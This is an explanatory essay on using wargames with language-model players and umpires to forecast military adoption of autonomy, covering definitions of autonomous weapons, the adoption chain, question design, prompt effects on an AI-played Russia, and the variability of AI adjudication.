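# Using Wargames with AI Players to Forecast Military Adoption of Autonomy

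## What wargames with AI players are, and what military autonomy means

A wargame is a structured exercise in which players on opposing sides make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences. The modern form comes from Prussia. In the 1820s an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote instructions for playing out tactical manoeuvres, and the chief of the general staff brought the game into the army after a demonstration in 1824, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017). Other armed forces copied it, and they still use wargames to train officers and test plans. In the past few years, researchers and armed forces have begun to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as some of the players. Some of the people running these games treat the results as hints of how states will fight and how much of the fighting they will hand over to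 machines.

Whether a game in which AI models make all the decisions is still a wargame is disputed. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, a wargame needs human players who make decisions, some source of friction (an enemy, scarce supplies, missing information) and consequences to which the players must respond. If an automated system makes the decisions, the handbook calls the exercise computer-assisted analysis. PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), an explainer from the Hoover Institution, also lists human players first among the four features of a wargame. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) concede that the correct name for a fully automated game is "simulated wargame", but they mostly write "wargame", which is now common usage. The distinction matters because, according to the handbook, wargames are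 valuable because people make the decisions, and an AI-only game removes those people.

### One turn of a game

A turn has the same four steps no matter who plays. Suppose a Blue destroyer is escorting merchant ships through a strait that Red claims. Each side is first briefed on where the ships are, what its government wants, and what its intelligence staff believe about the other side. Each side then decides what to do. Blue orders the convoy to keep going, while Red, unaware of this, sends fast boats to block the channel. Next comes adjudication, which means deciding what happens as a result of the moves. The boats might turn away at the last minute, or one might hit a merchant ship. Finally, the organisers brief both sides on the new situation, and the next turn begins. A run is one complete playing of the game.

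Adjudication deserves more attention than it usually gets. The early Prussian game settled combat with tables and dice. By the 1870s many umpires had switched to their own judgement because the rules were too slow, and both methods have survived, as Epstein recounts in *Thumb on the scale* (2026). Under rigid adjudication, a rulebook fixes the chance that the boats turn back and a die settles it. Under free adjudication, an experienced umpire simply rules. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rulebook's result and lets the umpire change it. (There are other ways. In a matrix game the players themselves discuss how likely an action is to succeed.)

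Epstein borrows the wargamer Stephen Downes-Martin's idea that the umpire is the "dominant player". For example, if the umpire rules that a boat rammed the merchant ship and killed six sailors, and Blue opens fire on the next turn, the umpire's ruling helped cause the escalation (a move to a more intense or wider use of force or threat).

### Games that teach, explore or test

*Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) sorts games by purpose. A teaching game makes a classroom idea such as deterrence real for students. An exploratory game brings experts together to find out what matters in a problem, such as what Blue's captain would want to know before firing. An analytic wargame is an experiment in which the designers vary one factor, hold the rest of the game fixed, assign players to groups at random and play many times. To learn whether an automatic defence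 mode makes Blue shoot sooner, they would run the strait game repeatedly, both with and without the mode available, and compare how soon Blue fires.

Goldblum and Reddie complain that people often mistake exploratory games for analytic ones. Playing a game once shows "a" potential future, as they put it, but not whether that future is likely.

Calling a wargame "analytic" guarantees little. NATO Allied Command Transformation has only two classes of game, learning and analytic, and counts games that merely explore a problem as analytic. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, use the strict definition and report that most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed had inadequate statistics and too few control runs. This is usually excusable because human players are expensive. *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), a practitioner's essay from Turn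 Zero, says that games normally get one or two runs with one group of people, compared with thousands when AI models play.

AI players appeal strongly to anyone who wants quantitative results, because they can play the same game many times. But a thousand runs with one model sample only that model's behaviour in that game, so they aren't equivalent to runs with a thousand different commanders.

### How a language model becomes a player

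A language model takes in text and produces more text. By itself it has no side, no rank and no record of the previous turn, so software has to supply these every time. Hogan and Brennen's program, Snow Globe, does this very simply. Each turn, the software assembles a prompt from the history of the game so far, a written persona, and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" In one of their test games, the persona of a dovish president was a single sentence about avoiding war at all costs and keeping the country sovereign if possible. The model writes a plan, and the rival's model writes another without access to the first. Another AI role, called control, combines the two plans into a story of what happens next, and the software adds that story to the history to end the turn. Hogan and Brennen found that adding the three words "Include unexpected consequences" to control's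 prompt was enough to get accidents and surprises into the story.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built something more elaborate, a nuclear crisis between two invented superpowers. Each player's role there comes with a leader's biography and temperament, a count of warheads and conventional strength, and an intelligence assessment of the other side. A turn then has three stages:

1. The model writes an assessment of the situation, of the opponent's credibility and of its own forecasting ability.
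2. It forecasts the opponent's next move and attaches a level of confidence.
3. It chooses a public signal and an actual move. The two need not match, which leaves room for bluffing.

The model chooses its move from 30 options, ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne described the options in words, without numbers, so that a numbered ladder would not anchor the choice. Software reveals both sides' moves at the same time and calculates the territory and forces lost. It occasionally raises a nuclear-level move by one to three rungs to represent an accident, and tells only the side whose move was changed that it was accidental. It then updates the record for the next turn. The record gives recent moves the most weight, and older moves fade from it, except for major betrayals.

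An AI player consists of a model, some pages of text that a designer wrote, and a rule about what counts as a move (anything in Snow Globe, one of 30 options in Payne's game). A game's result depends on all three. A human admiral also reacts to the designer's briefing, but draws on a career that the designer did not shape.

### The other jobs AI does in a game

Models now fill many roles in wargames. Turn Zero lists drafting the scenario, writing injects (events that the organisers feed into a game), playing the enemy, helping with adjudication and producing a first draft of the report. In Snow Globe, a person or a model can fill almost any role, so a human player can face an AI enemy or command a staff of AI advisers. Armed forces also combine human and AI players. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, describes a US competition that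 pits Marines and other service members against an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Afterwards, the human side can use a review tool that includes a language model.

These jobs differ greatly in how useful they are to a forecaster. An AI player provides evidence about how models decide, but an AI adviser is more relevant to military autonomy because an observer can watch people in a human-AI team accept the machine's recommendation, overrule it, or stop checking it. When people stop checking, they come close to delegation, which means giving a machine authority over a decision that a person would otherwise make.

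An AI umpire can spoil all the evidence that the players produce, even though its rulings are not themselves evidence about the players' decisions. When Epstein had AI judges rule a second time on the same actions with the same dice rolls, 14 to 16 per cent of outcomes changed under free adjudication and 3 to 6 per cent under semi-rigid adjudication. The problem is worse if models both play and umpire. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that their language then determines "both what an actor attempts and what becomes simulated reality". A model biased towards escalation would write aggressive moves and then aggressive consequences for them, so the run would seem to confirm that crises escalate. Using AI to write the scenario probably matters least, provided that a person reads the draft before play begins. A slanted scenario can do a lot of damage, but everyone can inspect the text.

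### A person in, on or out of the loop

Back to the destroyer. The crisis has gone badly, and Red has fired six anti-ship missiles that will arrive in eighty seconds.

With a person *in* the loop, the ship's computer detects the missiles, tracks them and ranks them by urgency, but it fires only at a target that an officer has selected. If the officer needs fifteen seconds for each target, the sixth decision comes ten seconds too late. With a person *on* the loop, the officer switches the system on and the computer picks targets and fires by itself. The officer watches and can stop it, for example if a track turns out to be an airliner. With the person *out* of the loop, the computer picks targets and fires in the same way, but nobody can stop it. All three arrangements could use the same radar, computer and interceptors.

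Autonomy in this sense has little to do with how clever the machine is. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, observes that American definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets and not on technological sophistication. It adds that international forums have no agreed definition. The American one is in Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). A weapon system counts as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". (In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive.)

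Under the directive, the destroyer with an officer *on* the loop already has an autonomous weapon system, because a stop button doesn't change who picks the target. The directive calls this kind "operator-supervised". The version with an officer *in* the loop is "semi-autonomous", even if the officer doesn't approve each target separately, because a semi-autonomous system may also engage a "specific target group" that the operator selects, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. Selecting the whole salvo of six missiles with one command would presumably qualify, but an order to shoot down any anti-ship missile that appears would not, because a general type of target is not a specific group. Just Security, a publication on law and national security, also draws the line at who judges the target, and finds it unclear how the Pentagon interprets the language about groups.

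The directive bans none of the three arrangements. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that protect crewed ships from sudden or saturating attack are exempt from that review, as long as they select only materiel targets (such as missiles, not people). The destroyer's on-the-loop mode could therefore go through ordinary approval channels, while the out-of-the-loop mode would need the senior officials' approval at both stages. Anyone who forecasts that a navy "will adopt autonomous weapons" should therefore specify which arrangement they mean.

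Much military AI also falls outside the usual picture of an autonomous weapon. For example, a model that advises an admiral doesn't launch anything. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should include the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and directs the weapons, as well as the drone or missile. In the wargames, Payne's models and Hogan and Brennen's presidents play leaders, not the software that runs a missile battery. A model's readiness to order a strike in these games is different from a navy's readiness to let a machine pick targets.

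### Three claims that one result might support

If an AI player commands Blue in 100 runs of the strait game and takes the officer out of the loop in 80 of them, what have we learned?

They have learned something about how this model behaves with this prompt in this game. Eighty out of 100 is reasonable evidence for that, though the result may not hold if the game changes. In League and Dawson's game, the AI players found ways out of a nuclear crisis until the researchers gave one side an explicit objective. This knowledge is useful to a navy that plans to put such a model on a commander's staff. Matlin argues that the proper use of open-ended AI wargames today is to test such models under stress.

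The 80 runs contain no direct evidence that human commanders would do the same. Testing that claim requires a human benchmark, meaning decisions by people in the same game. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model able to mirror human decisions in a wargame would be enough, given "how weird people are". That is a rather high standard, because a forecaster could use a model that reproduced the spread of human choices but missed the individual oddities. Someone would still have to measure that spread first.

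A further claim is that armed forces will adopt the system, which means funding it, fielding it, organising around it, writing rules for it and using it. Nobody in the strait game votes on a budget, sits on a review panel or writes doctrine, the official statement of how a force intends to fight. Having real admirals play Blue would not make the game a test of adoption, because they would only be deciding whether to use a mode that the scenario had already installed on their ship. NATO Allied Command Transformation warns against using wargames alone to predict likely outcomes, and "alone" seems the right qualification. If captains in a well-run game kept handing over control whenever the missiles came too fast, that would be a reason to expect navies to want the system. Whether navies buy it, and on what terms they let captains switch it on, depends on budgets, law and procurement, and evidence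 about those has to come from outside the game.

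## Choosing a question about adoption that a game can help answer

"Will armed forces adopt autonomy?" is too vague to forecast. It doesn't specify a force, a date or an event that would settle it, and it combines decisions made by different people. Engineers find out whether a system works, and legislators decide whether to fund it. A service decides which unit will own it, lawyers and staff officers write the rules, a commander permits its use, and someone in combat decides whether to switch it on. Anyone planning a game should pick one of these decisions and then check that the game includes it.

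John Hanley, a wargamer who contributed to *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), suggests some good questions for that check. Does the game include the actors who affect the outcome? Can they make the choices they could make in the real world? Do they have the information they would expect to have?

### The chain of adoption

The decisions form a chain of six links: technical readiness, money, organisation, rules and doctrine, authority given in the field, and use in combat. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes American drone programmes running into trouble at every link.

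Technical readiness is mostly a matter of engineering. With cheap guidance software, 70 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian drones reach their targets, up from 10 to 20 per cent. Full autonomy is much harder. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that can run on a drone perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions, and that Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 because people still outperform the autonomous systems. A crisis game can't reveal any of this, because how well Blue's automatic mode works in the game depends on the rulebook or the umpire.

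The people who fund military systems don't appear in a crisis game. The US Air Force has pushed for over a decade to retire its Global Hawk drone and spend the savings on one better suited to electronic warfare, but committees in Congress have repeatedly blocked it. The Pentagon promised that its Replicator programme would deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by its deadline in August 2025. The programme had no budget line of its own, so it depended on the services' money and contracts, and a committee of the services chose the drones. Most of the drones it delivered cost roughly $100,000 each.

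The Army's Shadow drone illustrates the organisation link. A former operator told Steckler that infantry units saw it as a "valued asset" for reconnaissance. Then the Army gave it to helicopter units to fly alongside Apaches, and those units saw it as "just a liability". It took too long to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that an Apache could fly in. Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed, yet the programme lasted until 2025. A game designer would probably have given Blue a working team of helicopters and drones, because that was what the Army officially had.

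Replicator also came without new doctrine, so units received drones but no guidance on how to fight with them. Missing guidance can keep a system from being used even when it is otherwise ready. In 2024, during the fighting with the Houthis, an American warship captain put off installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. A game with real captains could reproduce that hesitation, but only if the scenario offered them unfamiliar software rather than a mode everyone knows works. It could not reproduce the writing of the rules, which in the United States involves legislators as well as the armed forces, as in the vote reported in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

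For questions about authority in the field, a game can include the people who make the decisions. Pilots reported waiting five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The rules of engagement and the commanders who applied them accounted for much of that difference. Organisers can give a commander the eighty seconds from the destroyer example and observe which decisions the commander delegates.

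Use in combat is a mixed case. Players can decide whether to use a weapon, but the war itself is part of the scenario, and the kind of war greatly affects adoption. Ukraine cut its testing and approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Even in the United States, the maker of LUCAS, a cheap attack drone, won its contract in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat in the war with Iran less than a year later. Steckler expects a total war with an equal opponent to lower most barriers to adoption, but not all, because building factories and replacing Chinese components would still take time. A forecast about adoption should therefore state whether it assumes peace, a limited war or a fight for survival.

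### Causes that lie outside a crisis game

The political scientist Michael Horowitz has a theory about why some forces take up an innovation quickly and others slowly or never. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applies this "adoption capacity theory" to AI. It has two main variables:

- The financial requirement depends on what each unit of hardware costs and on whether the technology is commercial or purely military. Commercial technology usually spreads faster.
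- The organisational requirement depends on how far the innovation disrupts what a force sees as its critical task, and on whether it threatens the status of the force's elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

The higher these requirements are, the more slowly an innovation spreads. Horowitz's main example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but fell behind the American and Japanese navies. The British were the best in the world at fighting with battleships, so they mainly wanted aircraft as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and saw that a carrier could be a floating airfield.

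Horowitz also compared two American projects. Project Maven, software that analyses drone video, was fairly easy to adopt because it threatened nobody's standing. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier autonomously, would have been disruptive, and the military didn't fund its production. Maven has since grown into a system that sped up American targeting in Iran, where US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, according to Steckler. These outcomes fit the theory but only weakly confirm it, because Horowitz chose both cases and a drone can lose its funding for many reasons.

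Horowitz built his theory for major, mature innovations and concedes that it needs adapting for AI, which is more like electricity than like a particular weapon. He also warns that arguments from military culture can become circular, because it is hard to measure whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried. The same problem seems to apply to any measure of organisational capacity. Forecasters can avoid it by recording how disruptive a system looks before anyone knows whether the force adopted it.

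One proposal for the destroyer is to add an automatic firing mode to its existing radar and interceptors. This is mainly a software change and would preserve the captain's role. Another is to replace the destroyer with forty uncrewed boats, which would require new production lines and eliminate the kind of command on which naval officers build careers. Horowitz's theory gives a good reason to expect the navy to adopt the firing mode sooner. A crisis game would hide this difference because both options would already be available.

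Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, likewise argues that the American gap in military AI is institutional rather than technological. If that's right, crisis games usually leave out the most important causes of adoption.

### The dispute over prediction

Many wargamers would object to using a game to forecast. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming initiative, wrote in the Financial Times that wargames are "not crystal balls" (quoted in Rocky Mountain Navy's *Wargame SITREP 230322 N5/N7 Plans/Design*, a 2023 post on a hobby wargaming blog). Hoover's explainer for PolicyEd likewise says that games can explain why and how an outcome came about but don't predict what will happen in a crisis.

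Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), three wargamers at the US Naval War College, write in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* that wargames are "not predictive models" and that anyone who wants quantitative rigour from them has misunderstood the method. They worry that AI will make this misunderstanding worse. Players can argue with a human umpire who rules that a carrier survived a missile salvo, but people often just accept the same ruling from a model.

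In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Robert Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the same college two decades ago, calls the predictive value of what a game teaches "critical". Rubel argues that most games concern the future in some way, and that knowledge is valid if it helps to solve problems. It can only help if decisions affect what happens. If they do, someone who understands the likely consequences of each choice will do better than someone who guesses, and to that extent the knowledge is predictive.

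But Rubel also writes that a wargame "can never be truly predictive", because war depends on thousands of accidents that no decision-maker controls. A game's results are "conditional" and "indicative". They can point to possibilities and potential causal links, but someone must then judge whether these hold outside the game.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because neither thinks a game can reveal who will win. Hanley compares a single play of a wargame to a baseball game: you can't use one to predict the score of the next.

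Schneider's position is right about outcomes but incomplete, because an explanation drawn from a game can also yield predictions. Suppose a game suggests that captains hand over control because they have less than a minute to respond. If that is right, captains facing faster missiles should hand over control more often, a prediction that could turn out to be false. The PolicyEd explainer also calls for players who resemble real decision-makers and enough runs to generalise beyond a single case. Those requirements would be pointless if a game had no bearing on what people do outside it.

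A different weakness in Rubel's position is that he defines valid knowledge by its usefulness and then treats useful knowledge as predictive. A game can help a planner just by revealing a danger that nobody had considered, but it is of little use to a forecaster if it gives no idea how likely that danger is.

For anyone running AI players, the more important disagreement is over whether to count how often something happens across games. Rubel warns against attaching significance to such counts. In his example, several ships of one type are sunk in two games, which makes the type look vulnerable, but in one of the games the umpires sank ships on purpose to see how the players would handle the reports. Players also take risks they would avoid in reality, because no real lives are at stake, no subordinate is screaming at them for putting a unit in danger, and nothing follows the game's last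 move.

Rubel accepts statistics from a simple game that the same organisers repeat many times. Games with only AI players are easy to repeat that often, but the resulting statistics describe only how the model plays.

Rubel makes another exception for games about command and control. The staff in such a game really do pass messages and follow procedures, even though the battle is imaginary, so he would treat records of that activity as experimental data. By the same reasoning, if officers in a game use the AI adviser that their navy intends to buy, they really are trusting or overruling it, although without the fear they would feel in battle.

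Some findings are unconditional. Rubel describes a joint game that revealed that none of the American services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. This fact about their budgets came out because the services had to bring their plans together for the game. An AI player can't contribute a fact like this unless somebody has put it in the briefing.

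The Naval War College's Global game of 2000 is a warning for games about adoption. The scenario rewarded very fast decisions, and the game's directors pressed the small cell playing the national leadership to decide quickly and aggressively. The commanders struck first and won decisively, and the verdict afterwards was that networked speed of command was very valuable. Rubel, who watched the game, thinks the unrealistic political leadership invalidated that verdict. The new technology looked excellent partly because the game's design left out the people most likely to slow it down.

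### One vague question rewritten as three

Suppose a defence ministry asks, "Will navies hand the fighting over to machines?" A resolvable version needs a named actor, an event that a stranger could recognise, a deadline, a source that settles the answer and a rule for unclear cases. It also needs to define the technology, because there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons", as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A question about the United States can use the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, and should name that version so that a later update doesn't change the question's meaning while it is still open.

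Here are three possible rewrites:

1. On escalation: if one state's forces destroy another state's uncrewed military ship or aircraft between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, and the two have not exchanged fire in the previous 90 days, will the owner attack a crewed military target of the other state within 14 days? Statements by either government settle it, or matching reports from two international news agencies if the governments disagree. The first such incident counts.
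2. On delegation: by 31 December 2028, will the US Department of Defense publicly confirm that American forces have used an autonomous weapon system, as the 2023 directive defines it, in combat since 1 January 2027? Defence against incoming missiles and drones doesn't count. If the confirmation leaves it unclear who selected the target, the answer is no.
3. On doctrine: by 31 December 2028, will the US Navy release a new or revised doctrinal publication stating when a captain may let a weapon system select and engage targets without an operator's approval? The published text settles it, and a classified document doesn't count.

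A game can inform the escalation question directly, because the answer depends on what a government does after losing a drone, and players can face that same decision. Organisers could have players lose a crewed ship in half the runs and an uncrewed one in the other half, then compare the responses. The results may still be unreliable, because AI players need a human benchmark and human players may themselves be too aggressive, for the reasons Rubel gives. The question is conditional on someone destroying a drone, so the game doesn't have to predict whether that will happen. But if it doesn't happen, the question is void and the forecaster can't score the forecast.

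A game can help only indirectly with the delegation question. A game with naval officers might show how short the warning time must be before they switch on an autonomous mode. It can't show whether a suitable weapon will exist by 2028, whether officials will have approved it, whether American forces will be in a war where they want it, or whether the Pentagon will admit to using it. Forces could use such a weapon secretly and the question would still resolve as "no", so it is an imperfect substitute for a ministry that cares about use and not disclosure.

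A forecaster can learn hardly anything about the doctrine question from a game. A game might show that crews hesitate without guidance, which would give the Navy a reason to write some, but navies can ignore such findings for years. In the 1920s and 1930s, games at the Naval War College repeatedly indicated that an American fleet would need island bases on its way to the Philippines, but supporters of sailing there directly from Hawaii prevailed until the mid-1930s, as Rubel recounts.

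Official schedules and appointments are much better evidence here. For example, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Oliverio (2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*) describes as a response to slow acquisition. An internal memo sets near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A forecaster can check whether the Pentagon meets those deadlines without running a game.

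The organisers should agree the question with the sponsor and write it down before the first run. Downes-Martin and colleagues list a sponsor who thinks they already know the answer as a risk factor for a deceptive game. They advise letting sponsors play Red but never Blue or the umpire. An office that wants money for autonomous boats will be tempted to present what AI players chose in a crisis as a forecast of what the Navy will buy.

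## Building the game and its AI players

Once the organisers have written down the question, they can build a game around it. To compare crewed and uncrewed losses, they could run two versions of the strait game, one in which Red sinks a patrol boat with a crew aboard and one in which the boat is uncrewed. The designers still have to choose everything else, from the opening story to the umpire, and should keep it identical in both versions.

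### From the scenario to the limits on information

The scenario is written first, and it can determine the result before anyone moves. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that scenario writers tend towards the worst case. If a crisis game opens with China fully mobilised and committed to war while American forces are out of position, China always wins. Likewise, if both fleets in the strait are already at battle stations, war may follow whether Red sinks a crewed or an uncrewed boat. It's safer to write several openings, some calm and some tense, and check whether the difference between crewed and uncrewed boats appears in all of them.

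Designers also choose between real and invented countries. If the game names a real country, the model's decisions can reflect anything in its training data about that country. This helps if the question is about that country, but it makes it hard to tell what influenced the decisions. Using an invented name removes most of these associations, but it also removes the history that makes one navy behave differently from another.

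The designer next sets the objectives. League and Dawson suspect that escalation in these games comes from the stated objectives rather than the model's disposition, though they concede that three cases with a few runs each aren't enough to settle the question. An order to hold the strait whatever the losses nearly determines the result. Leaving the objective out doesn't make the game neutral, because the model will act on an implicit one that the designer can't see. The designer could reasonably copy the objective from a government's published policy, including what that government wants to avoid, and then vary it.

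The penalties for failure also matter. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) put three AI agents in a very simple game and changed only the rule that decides who is penalised when the group fails. It reports that, for seven models, the agents' behaviour depended on this rule as well as on the choice of model.

Players can either pick moves from a menu or write their own. A menu makes moves easy to count, but players can't choose anything the designer forgot to list. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) has each side pick a number from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch), with diplomacy and sanctions up to 5 and conventional operations from 6 to 8. Free-form moves allow surprises, but someone has to decide how severe each one is. For the strait game, the best compromise is probably to let Blue write its response freely and have two coders rate its severity on a scale without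 knowing which boat sank.

Simultaneous turns suit situations where neither side can wait to see what the other does. Studying retaliation requires sequential turns, at least at the crucial moment, because Blue has to know it has lost a boat before it can respond.

Designers must also choose how to give the players a memory of earlier rounds. A full transcript is the most faithful but grows long, while a shorter summary lets whoever writes it decide what the players remember. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* avoids the problem by scripting nine rounds of rising tension and letting the model decide only the tenth. Any difference in that last move must then come from the factor under study, in that case the language of the prompt. The strait game could script everything up to the sinking in the same way. However, the model might never have got itself into that crisis, and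 the game stops before anyone can see where its response leads.

Finally, each player should receive only what its side would know. Red and Blue need at least separate sessions, because a single session that writes both sides' moves has access to both sides' secrets. The organisers should also search the logs for leaks and discard the run if Red's sealed orders appear in Blue's reasoning.

### How a prompt shaped an AI Russia

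In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a game that shows how much of an AI player's character can come from its prompt. Fifteen defence attachés and other senior military representatives from twelve countries played NATO, while off-the-shelf ChatGPT 4.0, by then an old model, played Russia. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the game and the experts' views of it.

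The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored near Svalbard, inside Norway's exclusive economic zone, with an escort from the Northern Fleet. Both sides made their opening moves at the same time. NATO then responded to the AI's moves while a gamemaster added events and intelligence, and the AI moved last. The attachés had thirty minutes to reach a majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, though individual countries could still act. (Wolfe's main text has the five turns covering about a day in total, and an appendix has each turn covering about a day. In a game about pressure, that is a big difference.)

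The prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions and gave the Putin regime the largest. The Ministry of Defence's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' weight rose by 0.1 if the diplomatic backlash grew. An escalation penalty averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. The model had to take all this into account and produce one national decision per turn.

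The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia found much of the AI's play familiar, and its use of ambiguity and deniability realistic. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage and began deniable underwater operations. This split the attachés between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared losing the public argument.

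They also found this Russia too sensible. It never made a direct nuclear threat or did anything out of proportion, and one expert remarked that it was logical and measured, which people don't always say of the Kremlin. Wolfe traces most of the gaps to the prompt:

| What the experts missed | What the prompt contained | What Wolfe proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility and brinkmanship | A penalty on escalation, and no weight for emotion or for a belief that the other side will back down | Large shifts in risk tolerance, for example after a humiliation |
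| Leadership psychology, including personal contacts between heads of state | A large weight for the Putin regime, but nothing on Putin's temperament or appetite for risk | A profile of the leader that filters every decision |
| A clear purpose | Priorities, but no defined goal for the whole crisis | An objective fixed at the start and visible to the gamemaster |
| Reasons for each move | A request for a short rationale, but not for the alternatives | A record of the options that the AI rejected, and why |
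| Delays, corruption and bad information | Almost nothing, on the assumption that the model would supply them | Named officials, points of friction and scarce resources |

The lack of purpose was clearest when the AI proposed a UN-hosted conference on the Arctic environment that didn't lead to anything. The attachés also felt that pressure rose by similar steps whatever NATO did. The 0.1 adjustments made no meaningful difference, which isn't surprising, because a chat model reads weights as text and nothing forces it to do the arithmetic. Software could do that instead and give the model a plain instruction, such as that the president now listens to the generals. Averaging the three risks is also questionable, because a 90 per cent risk of NATO retaliation counts as only 37 per cent if the other two are 10 per cent each.

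These explanations are plausible but untested. Wolfe reports only one run of the game with one prompt, and also blames the model's training, which favours reasoned, consensus-style answers. Running the game again without the escalation penalty would help separate the penalty's effect from that of the training. The game also had no human Red team for comparison, so the judgment of realism rests on expert opinion.

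Wolfe's remedies would make the AI a better practice opponent, but they carry a risk for forecasters. If a designer writes that Russia lashes out when humiliated, the AI will probably play it that way, and the run will illustrate the designer's theory of Russia without testing it. A forecaster should settle the leader's profile before the first run and also run the game with at least one rival profile, written by someone who disagrees with the first.

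The AI made some factual errors unrelated to its temperament. It justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" with the 1974 SOLAS convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention provides for no such zones. It also offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland. The gamemaster was checking only for obvious errors.

The attachés also found the AI's operational planning shallow, and newer models still have that weakness. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, sixteen models failed 54 per cent of the items their plans should have covered, usually by leaving them out. They failed 42 per cent of the items the material stated outright and 67 per cent of those they had to infer.

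### Getting the players to follow the rules

AI showed a similar mix of good storytelling and poor detail that same month in *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*, the first AI-enabled wargame experiment at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases. In the first, AI played a complete game by itself, and the story stayed coherent but the procedure broke down critically. In the second, people played with help from the AI, which was good at teaching the rules but bad at applying them accurately. For the third, the centre put the rules into structured formats and schemas, and compliance with the rules and the clarity of rulings improved significantly.

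A schema is a form with fixed fields. Instead of writing that a brigade pushes east before the mud sets in, a player has to name the unit, the route and the fuel, and software can reject the move if the unit has no fuel. The centre's account gives no error counts, and the people involved had already been through one cooperative game, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Still, fixed forms take little effort, and there seems to be little reason not to use them for anything a rulebook can check.

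AI-only games need such checks most, because no human is at the table to object. The Latvian attaché caught the invented safety zone, but an opposing model might have started negotiating over its boundaries and so made the zone part of the game.

### The model as umpire

Simulation software, people, a language model or some mixture of these can adjudicate a game. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk describe a very expensive example, the US Naval War College's Global 21, which had over 700 participants, ran for nine 20-hour days and based its combat adjudication on modelling and simulation. Few organisers can afford that, and a combat simulation is little help in judging how a parliament would react to the sinking of a ship. Language models are a cheaper option. A few seminars at the US Army War College tried them to speed up adjudication,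 after games with strict rules and laborious rulings had produced mixed results in class (War Room, 2026).

How much can a model's rulings change? Epstein tested this by taking 378 player actions from nine games and having different adjudicators rule on them with the dice held fixed. In these games a player states the odds that an action will work, and the rulebook turns the odds into a target for a 20-sided die:

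target = (100 − stated percentage) / 5 + 1

An action with stated odds of 60 per cent has a target of 9. Arguments for and against the action can add up to three points to the roll or subtract up to three from it. In Epstein's example, the roll is 10 and the rules add 2, so the total of 12 beats the target and the action succeeds. An AI umpire allowed to use its own judgement set the target for the same action at 12 and added nothing, so the same roll failed.

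Replacing the rulebook with a panel of four AI models as adjudicator changed which actions succeeded far more than how many. The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, more than one in ten. It turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. An organiser who checked only the AI umpire's overall success rate would have noticed almost no difference.

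Whether those reversals change a game's conclusions depends on how many rulings each conclusion rests on. One of the exercise's published findings depended on a single action in each game, which took 15 rulings in all. It appeared in six of nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. With one AI umpire, it appeared in eight games on the first attempt and six on the second. Another finding rested on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games on every adjudicator's first attempt, and in eight on one repeat. In the strait game, the whole outcome might depend on whether the umpire rules that Red's boat fired deliberately, so the designers should script that fact instead of leaving it to the umpire.

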